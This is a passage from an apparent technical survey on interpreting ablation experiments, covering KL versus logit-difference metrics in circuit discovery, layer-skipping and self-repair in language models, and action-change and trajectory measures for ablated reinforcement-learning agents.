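Conmy and colleagues preferred KL to the logit difference because KL doesn't require anyone to choose a right and a wrong answer, and because the logit difference can overshoot. Removing a head that opposes the right answer raises the logit difference, so an algorithm that maximises it will discard such heads and produce a circuit that scores higher than the full model. On the "John and Mary" task, some small circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Aiming to match the model's logit difference didn't solve the problem, because whether a connection looked useful then depended on whether the network was above or below the target at that moment. KL can't overshoot,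 because any departure from the original model raises it above zero.

They tested both choices on tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand. The scores below measure how well each method separates connections in the known circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly chance. "Task measure" means the logit difference or, on the second task, a difference in probability. The last two columns show an older method that ranks components by how sensitive the chosen measure is to them.

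| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task measure | Older method, KL | Older method, task measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Completing code documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

KL helped ACDC a great deal on the first two tasks. Conmy and colleagues describe the third as an exception to KL's advantage, though ACDC's two scores on it are almost equal. The older method did slightly better with the task measure on all three tasks, so the benefit of KL seems to depend on how the algorithm uses it. ACDC deletes connections one after another, so overshooting can do harm at many steps.

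The known circuits are also an imperfect standard. On the documentation task, the full model had an average logit difference of 0.48 in favor of the right variable name. The average for the hand-found circuit, as Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it, was −1.6, meaning that it typically gave a wrong name a higher logit. A method that recovers this circuit can therefore score well without finding a set of components that does the task.

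KL also did not reliably find the heads that oppose the right answer. On the name task, ACDC with KL recovered them only at a very low threshold, which also let in many heads that earlier work had not identified. With the logit difference, ACDC never found them, because it deletes a component when doing so increases the logit difference. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that the logit difference reveals such heads when researchers patch them one at a time, since the sign of the effect then identifies them.

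KL is still used for similar purposes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts and requires the output to stay close in KL to the original model's when it wholly or partly removes parts judged unnecessary.

### Distance from the original and task accuracy

KL, total variation and token flips measure how much the output changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. Changing "sofa" to "couch" can move as much probability as changing "Rome" to "Paris". Felicio compares two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B. Both versions had a KL of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and nearly the same token-flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

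*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a larger scale, with 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, those with higher KL tended to have lower test scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 for the two models. Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations shrank to 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

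Their explanation separates the number of answer flips from the direction of those flips, since the change in accuracy depends on both. Among the near-original versions, KL correlated with the number of flips (0.94 for one model and 0.55 for the other) but did not correlate significantly with their direction. In badly damaged versions, most flips were for the worse, so KL predicted accuracy well.

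The near-zero correlations are less conclusive than they appear, because Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the near-original group partly by where the correlation stopped being significant. They got similar results when they defined the group by test score instead, but restricting the range of either variable tends to weaken a correlation, and the groups contained only 16 to 22 versions. A separate test on coding problems is more convincing. They compared one compressed version with each of five others, using problems that only one of the two solved. The version with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it only 42.3% to 49.4% of the time, so choosing by KL was no better than chance.

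*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed components from two models that combine attention with another way of carrying information forward from earlier tokens. KL did not predict how much each removal reduced accuracy on two sets of exam questions, and in one of the models the correlation was −0.07. But this KL came from the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into token probabilities. Later layers can amplify or correct a disturbance there, so the result is weaker evidence about KL at the model's final output.

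## Changes in the activations of later layers

Later layers can amplify an ablation's effect, correct it or not respond to it before it reaches the output. Researchers tell these cases apart by recording the later layers' activations with and without the ablation. Sometimes these layers make up for most of the loss, so a component that contributed a great deal looks unimportant in any measurement of the output.

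### Skipping one layer

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer of a language model affects the layers after it. They ran a prompt through the model and stored the residual stream $h_\ell$ at the input to every layer $\ell$. Then they ran the same prompt with one layer skipped (a zero ablation) and stored the new stream $\bar h_\ell$. A layer's contribution is the stream after it minus the stream before it. For each later layer, they calculated

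$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\lVert (h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell)-(\bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell)\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert},$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose a layer normally adds (3, 4) to the stream, a vector of length 5, and adds (3, 1) after the skip. The difference is (0, 3), so the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6.

A value of 1 means the change is as large as the original contribution. A layer scores 1 if its contribution disappears, doubles, or keeps its length but turns by 60 degrees. The value therefore doesn't show whether a later layer is compensating for the skip or has been disrupted by it.

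The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues kept the largest relative change at any token in any of the ten problems. They chose the maximum because some later layers may matter only rarely. They also measured the change in the output probabilities as the Euclidean distance between the two distributions. Moving a probability of 0.5 from one token to another gives a distance of 0.71.

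A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured only the tokens after that position. Any effect on those tokens must come from information that the layer computed at earlier tokens and attention heads carried forward.

### Three readings of the same late layers

For layers in the second half of the model, the measurements point in different directions.

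| Measurement | Effect of skipping a late layer | Role it would suggest on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers' contributions, all tokens | small | does little that other layers need |
| Output probabilities, all tokens | about as large as for early layers | as important as an early layer |
| Later layers and outputs, future tokens only | very small, except for a few layers near the top | computes nothing the model reuses |

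Combining these readings, Csordás and colleagues suggest that each late layer adjusts the probabilities for the current token mostly independently of the other late layers. In further support, they applied the logit lens after every layer and found that the intermediate predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the effect on future tokens faded.

The size of the residual stream probably explains part of the first reading. The stream grows as layers add to it, and each layer receives a version rescaled to a standard length. In Llama 3.1 70B, a layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the model. Removing a small addition from a long vector hardly changes its direction, so the next layer receives almost the same input. The model also computes logits from the rescaled stream, but they may be much more sensitive to the directions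 in which late layers write.

Taking the maximum makes the second reading, that late layers are as important for the output as early ones, the least secure of the three. Suppose that skipping a layer causes a large change at only one token in a thousand, and that the ten problems contain 2,000 tokens in total. If those tokens occur independently, the sample has an 86% chance ($1-0.999^{2000}$) of including at least one, and the layer would then score as high as one that matters at every token. A high maximum may therefore come from a single token, although a low maximum is convincing evidence that the layer had little effect anywhere in the sample.

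Taking the maximum of the relative change creates another problem. If a later layer adds almost nothing at some token, the denominator is tiny, and a trivial change there can produce the largest value in the sample. Reporting the median and the share of tokens above some threshold would show whether this had happened. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) partly moves away from the maximum. Its maps of effects between layers still use the maximum over examples and positions, but its summary of how deep the important layers lie takes the maximum within each example and then averages over examples.

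Skipping layer 10 can change layer 60 a lot even if layer 60 doesn't depend directly on layer 10's output, because all the layers in between change too. To find direct dependence, Csordás and colleagues removed a layer's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, without letting the change propagate. Most pairs of layers showed little direct effect on future tokens, but a few isolated pairs showed a strong one. These pairs could belong to mechanisms that span several layers, such as induction heads.

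The general pattern held for Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters and for two of the three Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, however, early layers also had little effect on one another's computation at future tokens. The model seemed to accumulate their results and begin combining them only around layer 40. A low reading for an early layer of this model would be weak evidence that the layer is unimportant, since much later layers use its output.

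### A test on protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to protein language models, which treat a protein as text with amino acids as tokens. It tests 26 models from seven families on 40 protein sequences.

Many of these models predict hidden amino acids from the whole sequence instead of processing it from left to right, so they have no future tokens. Siji and colleagues therefore hid 15% of the amino acids, skipped a layer at randomly chosen positions, and measured the effect at the hidden positions where they had not skipped it. They repeated this four times per sequence and, like Csordás and colleagues, reported the maximum.

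Skipping late layers usually had little effect on later computation at these positions, and in several model families the contrast with earlier layers grew with model size. In the largest ESM2 model (15 billion parameters), skipping much of the second half had little effect on subsequent layers.

The clearest exception was ESM3, which accepts both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure. Its early layers had the weakest effects on both later layers and the output. In roughly the first 60% of its layers, the activations for a protein's sequence closely resembled those for the same protein's structure, but they diverged after that. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form. This is plausible, but skipping such a layer should then damage everything that depends on the common form, unless neighbouring layers do much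 the same thing.

The protein study supports only the third of the Llama readings. Because it measured only positions where the layer had run normally, it doesn't show how much a late layer matters for predicting the amino acid at its own position. The evidence that late layers in protein models refine predictions comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers compared predictions from every layer with laboratory measurements of mutations. In the larger models of most families, these predictions improved little over the last layers. But in ESM3 they improved mainly in the later layers, which agrees with the skipping results.

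### Self-repair

When later layers respond to an ablation in a way that offsets the loss, researchers call it self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it by comparing a layer's direct and total effects. Let $Y$ be the logit of the token that the original model ranks first, $Z$ the layer's output and $\tilde z$ its replacement value. Let $M$ stand for the outputs of all the other layers, with original values $m$. Then

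$$\text{direct effect} = Y\big(\text{do}(Z=\tilde z,\ M=m)\big)-Y, \qquad \text{total effect} = Y\big(\text{do}(Z=\tilde z)\big)-Y.$$

Only the total effect lets later layers respond. Because the logits are a sum, the gap between the two is the change in what the later layers contribute, apart from the effect of the final rescaling:

$$\text{total effect} \approx \text{direct effect} + \text{compensation}.$$

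McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, using replacement values from other prompts in the same collection. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the loss from removing the layer's own contribution alone. One would expect it to be larger, since an ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt layers that depend on it.

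In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Later feedforward blocks, which lowered the logit of the top token in the original model, lowered it less after the ablation.

At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. This figure measures how regular the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. Early layers, by contrast, had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because the model uses their output mainly as input to other layers.

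This model was trained without dropout, so the results also rule out one explanation researchers had suspected, that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Across several model families, later layers partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the second half of the model. But the amount varied greatly from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's whole contribution, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor estimate of self-repair in any particular case.

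### A head worth 2 logits that costs only 0.6

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.6. The direct effect is −2 and the total effect is −0.6, so later components offset 1.4, or 70%, of the loss. At least two very different networks could produce these figures.

| Contribution to the right answer's logit | Network with cancellation | Network with a backup |
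|---|---|---|
| Head, before and after ablation | 2.0, then 0 | 2.0, then 0 |
| Later component, before and after | −1.4, then 0 | 0, then 1.4 |
| Sum, before and after | 0.6, then 0 | 2.0, then 1.4 |
| Total effect of the ablation | −0.6 | −0.6 |

In the network with cancellation, a later component removes most of what the head writes, even without ablation. The head's net contribution is 0.6, so the total effect is correct and the direct effect overstates the head's importance. In the network with a backup, the head normally supplies the full 2 logits, and another component takes over only when the head is missing. The direct effect therefore better describes the head's normal contribution, which the total effect understates.

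Rushing and Nanda ask whether a fully compensated component is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for". In the network with a backup, the head is important to how the original model produces its answer, but it is also largely redundant because the backup takes over when the head is ablated. Calling this head "unimportant" would be wrong, though the word would be fairly accurate for a head whose output later components cancelled completely.

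A researcher can distinguish the two networks by recording the later component's activations before and after the ablation, not just how much they change. The output alone isn't enough, since the ablation lowers the logit by 0.6 in both.

### Cancellation in the original model

Much of the apparent repair seems to come from weaker cancellation. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the response to small sets of neurons that had been reducing a head's effect and reduced it less once the head was ablated. In Llama 7B, the most responsive neuron in the last feedforward layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied by prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

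Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found cancellation on a much larger scale without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. It averaged about −0.2 for neighbouring layers, while layers further apart showed no such opposition.

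To test whether one layer was responding to the other, they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the size of that contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing contribution instead, most strongly in early layers. They caution that this last result may involve other kinds of self-repair, because removal puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use.

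The correction was also selective, with the next layer reversing some directions in the earlier layer's output almost completely and reinforcing others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, though they didn't test this directly. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this correction between neighbouring layers. Since researchers have found self-repair in GPT-2, such correction can't explain all self-repair.

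Ahmad and colleagues make the strongest case that compensation is already present before an ablation. They gave four language models statements to judge true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict. The later components responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switched on only after a serious loss would have shown no response at first and then a jump.

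The responses of 68 of the 81 later components differed reliably from zero. As the original signal weakened, 52 of them supported the right verdict more and 16 supported it less. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted two intermediate steps with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task. But it doesn't show that all these components opposed the answer in the original model, because a component that already helped a little and gradually helped more would also produce a straight line. The researchers selected components linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for others.

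### Compensation by rescaling

Some compensation doesn't come from later components at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda express the effect for a head with nothing after it as

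$$\text{change in logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\times\text{original logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\times\text{change in direct effect}.$$

Suppose the correct answer's logit is 20 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing a head that directly contributes 2 to that logit changes it by $0.02\times20-1.02\times2=-1.64$. The drop is 0.36 smaller than the head's direct effect, even though no other component's output has changed.

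Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. These figures needn't conflict, because moving a neuron's activation towards its value on the opposite statement may not shorten the residual stream as removing a head does.

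### Real backups

The best evidence for backups comes from the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight heads that earlier research had identified as backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

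To check that the backups' response was protecting the answer, Gong and colleagues ablated the main heads again but held the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups were responsible for part of the repair. They already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their response grew as the researchers removed more of the main heads. This is closer to the gradual response that Ahmad and colleagues describe than to a switch.

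Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfect backup can be impossible to recognise by testing one component at a time in the original model, however sensitive the measure. They construct a backup and an irrelevant component that have the same activations and the same local influence on the output, and ablating either one alone has no effect. Ablating the backup changes the output only after the main component has been removed.

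The method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the original model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks candidates by how much their effect on the output grows. It separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the original model. Simply measuring the change in each head's direct contribution to the right name did slightly better, at 0.97. That comparison is partly circular, because researchers had originally identified the backups in much the same way.

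In tests on other mechanisms, the method's rankings agreed only weakly with a direct measurement of how much each head repaired. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged about 0.12. Outside this well-studied task, growth in a head's effect is a reason to test whether the head is a backup, but weak evidence that it is one.

Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often dropped immediately after an ablated layer and recovered in later ones, but in one model, TabPFN(2.5), it typically didn't recover after an early layer was ablated. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in an image model with disturbances of equal size that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. Compensation depended on the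 block's content, not just the disturbance's size, so rescaling or general robustness probably can't explain all of it.

### Reading internal and output changes together

A large change inside the network may have no effect on its output. In the example at the start, a layer's contribution changed from (3, 4) to (3, 1), a relative change of 0.6. If neither the later layers nor the model's output matrix uses the second number, the model's answer stays the same. Measuring only what a layer adds to the stream, rather than all of its internal activations, avoids part of this problem because it leaves out activity that the layer's own output matrix discards. But it still includes changes that nothing after the layer uses.

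A small relative change can also have a large effect on the logits. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 50, and an ablation changes that vector by a length of 2, a relative change of only 0.04. If the change points in the direction that most favors the right answer, and each unit of length in that direction adds 0.7 logits, the change adds 1.4 logits. This equals all the compensation in the earlier example, but it would barely show on a map of relative changes. The weak effects between late layers in Llama therefore don't rule out self-repair there.

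The usual response to both problems is to report internal and output changes together. Siji and colleagues do this to measure how strongly a change spreads through the network and how much of it affects the predictions. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also plots both effects of skipping each layer, for Qwen 2.5 models with and without extra training for long reasoning.

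| | Output changes little | Output changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers change little | the component probably matters little on these inputs | the component mostly writes straight to the output |
| Later layers change a lot | later layers compensate, or nothing uses the changes | later layers depend on the component, or the ablation has disrupted them |

When later layers change a lot but the output changes little, another run can help show whether the later layers are compensating for the ablated component. The researcher ablates the component again while holding all the later layers at their original outputs. If the loss grows from 0.6 logits to 2, the later layers had been compensating, and the researcher can compare each layer's contribution before and after the ablation to see whether they stopped cancelling the component's output or began to replace it. If the loss stays at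 0.6, the changes in later layers either had no effect on the answer or cancelled one another out.

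## Actions and trajectories of reinforcement learning agents

An agent's return is a single number for a whole episode, so two ablated agents can earn the same return while behaving differently. Ablations are also harder to interpret in agents than in classifiers because each action changes what the agent sees next.

### Equal returns from different failures

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained an agent on each of three control tasks. In the first, the agent slides a cart along a rail to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. The second requires only the balancing, and the third requires swinging up a pendulum without a cart. Each policy network had two hidden layers, with 400 and 300 units. The researchers set a block of neighbouring units to zero, covering between 5% and 90% of one layer, and moved the block along the layer ten units at a time.

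Two of these ablations each halved the return on the first task. After one of them, the agent swung the pole up, held it briefly, dropped it and tried again. After the other, the agent also dropped the pole soon after swinging it up, but the pole then spun at high speed until the episode ended. Anyone who compared only the returns would have treated the two ablations as equivalent.

Meyes and colleagues also compared returns across the tasks. Zeroing 30% of the first layer usually harmed the two agents that had to swing something up, but it didn't affect the agent that only balanced. Zeroing 30% of the second layer nearly always seriously harmed the two agents that controlled a cart, but often had little effect on the pendulum agent. They suggest that the first layer represents the swing-up and the second represents control of the cart.

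This is plausible, but three returns per layer are weak evidence for it. Each task had its own network, so the comparison is between the first layers of three different networks. The balancing agent's original return was exactly 1,000, which suggests it earned one point per step for keeping the pole up. If so, an ablated agent that wobbled badly but never dropped the pole would earn the same return as the original.

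Some ablations raised the return. Meyes and colleagues suggest that certain units compete and that removing one side helps. But they seem to have recorded only one episode per ablation. With dozens of ablations per layer, a few could outscore the original network by luck, at least in tasks where the starting position varies. The trajectories would help settle this, since a real improvement should show up as a faster swing-up or a steadier balance.

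### Activations along a trajectory

To learn more about the failures, Meyes and colleagues recorded the network's activations throughout each episode and first calculated the correlation between each unit's activation and the agent's action. A unit that is active only when the cart moves right, for example, would have a strong correlation. They expected strong correlations to go with low returns. When they zeroed units 100 to 119 in the first layer, the remaining correlations grew and the agent failed, as expected. The agent also failed when they zeroed units 270 to 289, but the correlations were weak. In the pendulum task, the strongest correlations went with the highest returns. The researchers adjusted the hypothesis to fit each exception, which leaves it with little predictive value.

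The second analysis used UMAP, which draws a flat map that places similar activation patterns close together. Each of the episode's 1,000 steps became a point on the map. The original agent's activations followed one path during the swing-up, jumped to another while it steadied the pole, and then alternated between two paths as the cart moved back and forth. The activations of the agent that kept dropping the pole never reached those two paths, and those of the agent with the spinning pole traced a ring.

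These maps show roughly when and how each agent failed, which is much more than the return shows. But both analyses used activations from the ablated agent's own trajectory, so they mix the ablation's effect on the network with its effect on the sequence of situations the network encounters. A spinning pole gives a network the same inputs repeatedly, so almost any network would trace a ring. A plot of the pole's angle over time might have been just as informative.

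Meyes and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to other networks or tasks. They studied one trained agent per task, so they cannot tell whether a second training run would put the same function in the same block of units.

### Agents that score without looking

An unchanged return is hard to interpret when an agent can earn it without using its input. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents on Atari games while leaving the weights of their image-processing layers at random starting values. In the first trained layer, the agents often used just a few of the 64 neurons. Norton then zeroed all the active neurons.

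In the game Freeway, an agent that presses "up" at every step without looking at the screen earns about 65% of the best possible return. The ablation had no effect on the return of some of Norton's Freeway agents, but it reduced the return of two others to 0.0. Norton concludes that the active neurons did nothing useful in the unaffected agents but carried essential information in the other two.

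The conclusion about those two agents doesn't follow from the drop in return alone. Suppose one of them had learned to press "up" all the time, and its preference for "up" came from a neuron that stays on regardless of what is on the screen. Zeroing the neuron would remove the preference and the return, even though the neuron carried no information about the game. It would help to measure how often the original agent pressed "up", and to measure the return after replacing the neurons' outputs with their averages, which would preserve a constant preference but remove any response to the screen.

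Pong has the opposite problem, because the return can't fall below −21. Norton ablated the active neurons of three Pong agents at 47 training checkpoints and got −21 every time. Norton takes this as evidence that the neurons were already necessary at the first checkpoint, before the agents had improved. The result is convincing for the finished agents, which originally scored between 14 and 19, but it is nearly uninformative for the earliest ones, because they were already losing nearly every point and their return could barely fall.

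### Changed actions in identical states

A more direct measure is the action-change rate, the share of states in which the ablated agent chooses a different action from the original. Both networks receive the same states, so any difference comes from the ablation. For agents that sample their actions, researchers can compare the most probable actions or calculate the total variation distance between the two action distributions. This distance is the smallest share of choices on which agents sampling from the two distributions could differ.

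*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) used this measure to test what a group of channels does. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes, but during training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer had activations that seemed to track the cheese.

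They replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze and checked the agent's most probable action at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The replacement came from a different maze in both conditions, so most of the effect probably depends on the cheese's location. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information, or that activations from another maze disturb the network slightly.

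In a related experiment, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. They also tested 11 randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The effects look tiny here, and the contrast between the two conditions is much weaker than at the decision squares. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because a change in probability needn't change the most probable action. But the main reason the effects look weaker is probably dilution, much as overall accuracy dilutes damage to a single class. Most squares in a maze lie in corridors, where the agent has only one sensible way to go and the cheese's location hardly matters. By comparison, the cheese's location made no clear difference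 for the random channels.

Mini and colleagues note that they may have picked channels with an unusually large effect on actions in general. That could explain why the cheese-tracking channels had more effect than the random ones even when the cheese was in the same place.

An action-change rate is hard to judge on its own. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical Atari agent, a single training update changes the preferred action in about 10% of all states. Training involves a great many updates, so an agent can change 10% of its choices without any major change in what it has learned. Many of these changes are probably between actions that the agent rated almost equally. An ablation that changes 10% of actions is therefore not obviously important, and researchers need to compare it with other ablations of the same size.

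If an intervention is meant to produce a particular action, researchers can count a success only when the agent takes that action. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did this with an agent that plays a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They edited the agent's activations to make it push a box in a chosen direction, which worked in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The second figure allows for the agent's tendency to avoid pushing a box where it would get stuck, but it is also higher because any of three attempts can succeed. An ablation has no intended action, so researchers can measure only how often the agent's action changes.

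### From changed actions to changed episodes

A low action-change rate can still affect most episodes. If an ablation changes each action with probability $r$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one changed action in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-r)^T.$$

If an ablation has a 1% chance of changing the agent's action at each step, 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one changed action. If the chance is 0.1%, the share is 9.5% for 100-step episodes and 63% for 1,000-step episodes.

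Independence is a strong assumption, because changed actions tend to cluster in particular states. A rate of 1% means an average of one changed action per 100-step episode. The ablation could change exactly one action in every episode, or it could change every action in one episode out of a hundred and none in the other 99. The average rate is the same in both cases, so the share of affected episodes is also worth reporting.

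An ablation can change an agent's actions without changing how the episode ends. In a maze, a wrong step may only delay the agent until it steps back, while a single wrong push in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable. Agents can also recover from a bad plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced their Sokoban agent into a poor plan and then stopped intervening, it usually found a better one and followed it. An ablation, however, normally stays in place for the whole episode, so recovery depends on whether the rest of the network can handle the new situation. The agent that dropped the pole and tried again could handle it at least partly, but the one with the spinning pole could not.

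Mini and colleagues measure the combined effect of many action probabilities with the normalised path probability. For the shortest path from the start to a chosen square, let $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ be the probability of the correct action at step $i$. The measure is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the $t$ steps:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

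Without the root, the measure would be the probability of walking straight to the square. That probability shrinks as paths get longer, and the root makes near and distant squares comparable. If every correct action has a probability of 0.9, the measure is 0.9 for a path of any length.

They used it to test edits that place a strong signal for cheese at a chosen square. These edits add information, so they aren't ablations, but the measure would work for either. In mazes 13 squares wide, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. This difference compounds with each step. On a 20-step path with these values, the probability of walking straight to the target would be about four times as high with all 11 channels, though still below 0.1%. An agent that hesitates or takes a wrong step may still get there eventually.

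The geometric mean can also hide the effect of a single decisive choice. Suppose the correct action has a probability of 0.99 at 19 of the 20 steps but only 0.01 at the decision square. The agent would walk straight to the target less than 1% of the time, yet the normalised path probability would be 0.79. When an ablation affects one decision, researchers should therefore measure the action probabilities at that decision.

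### Replaying recorded states and running freely

Researchers usually measure the action-change rate with a replay, the agent's equivalent of teacher forcing. They show the ablated agent the states that the original agent passed through and record the actions it chooses, but those actions don't affect the next state. In a free run, the ablated agent's actions do affect which states it reaches next.

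If the game has no randomness and both agents always take their most probable action, the ablated agent playing on its own would leave the original trajectory at the first changed action in the replay. Later states in the replay may be ones it would never reach.

Suppose an agent steers a car, and an ablation makes it steer one degree too far to the right. In a replay, the recorded images always show the car in the middle of its lane, because the original agent was driving. The ablated agent's error therefore stays at one degree. In a free run, the car drifts, and the agent may either correct its course near the edge of the lane or leave the road. The replay would give the same result in both cases.

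Recorded actions can also carry some of the information that an ablation was supposed to remove. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, studied this by training networks to predict the choices of simulated players, who repeatedly chose among four options with drifting rewards. Xie ablated the input rather than a component, replacing the rewards a player had received with another player's but keeping the first player's recorded choices.

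In one version of the task, players chose based only on rewards, apart from some random choices. A language model trained on these choices predicted them almost as well as the players' own decision rule did, with a loss of 0.39 compared with 0.36. Replacing the rewards raised the rule's loss by 2.07 but the language model's by only 0.19. Past choices probably explain much of this gap, since a player who keeps picking the same option has probably been rewarded for it. A model trained without rewards still had a loss of only 0.48, compared with 1.39 for random guessing.

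The language model's small response was therefore a poor guide to how much the players relied on rewards. This matters for anyone who studies an agent by ablating a second network that imitates it. It also means a replay can understate an ablation's effect on the agent itself, especially if the agent uses its earlier actions as input. In a free run, those actions would soon reflect the missing information.

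Xie also provides a way to check whether two networks respond to an ablation in the same way. For each action $a$, let $v(a)$ be the change in its probability in one network and $u(a)$ the change in the other. The response error is

$$\tfrac12\sum_a |v(a)-u(a)|,$$

averaged over all the recorded states. If an ablation makes "left" more probable by 0.3 in one network and less probable by 0.3 in the other, with "right" changing by the opposite amounts, both have a total variation of 0.3. The response error is 0.6, which correctly shows that they responded in opposite ways.

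Replays and free runs measure different things, and they are most useful together. A researcher can also reverse the replay by putting the original network into states that the ablated agent reached. In the pole task, for example, the original network could take over while the pole is spinning. If it regains control, the ablated units are probably needed for the recovery. If it also fails, the agent never learned to handle a spinning pole, and the ablation's main effect was to start the spinning.

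### Failures sorted by cause

When an agent can fail an episode for several reasons, counting each kind of failure separately can show what an ablation damaged. An experiment with the video game CoinRun did this on a large scale. The agent must reach a coin while avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies, and its only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin. In the middle of the network, researchers found one direction in activation space that responded to buzzsaws and another that responded to enemies moving left.

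They tried to blind the agent to each hazard by editing the weights of the next layer so that it no longer read the corresponding direction. If $v$ is the direction, the edit multiplies the activations by

$$P = I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

before that layer uses them. This removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest. The edit changes weights, which an ordinary ablation doesn't, but its effect is close to setting the direction to zero. The researchers tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent on levels where the buzzsaws were present but invisible.

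| Cause of failure | Original | Buzzsaw edit | Left-moving enemy edit | Original, invisible buzzsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% | 32.20% |
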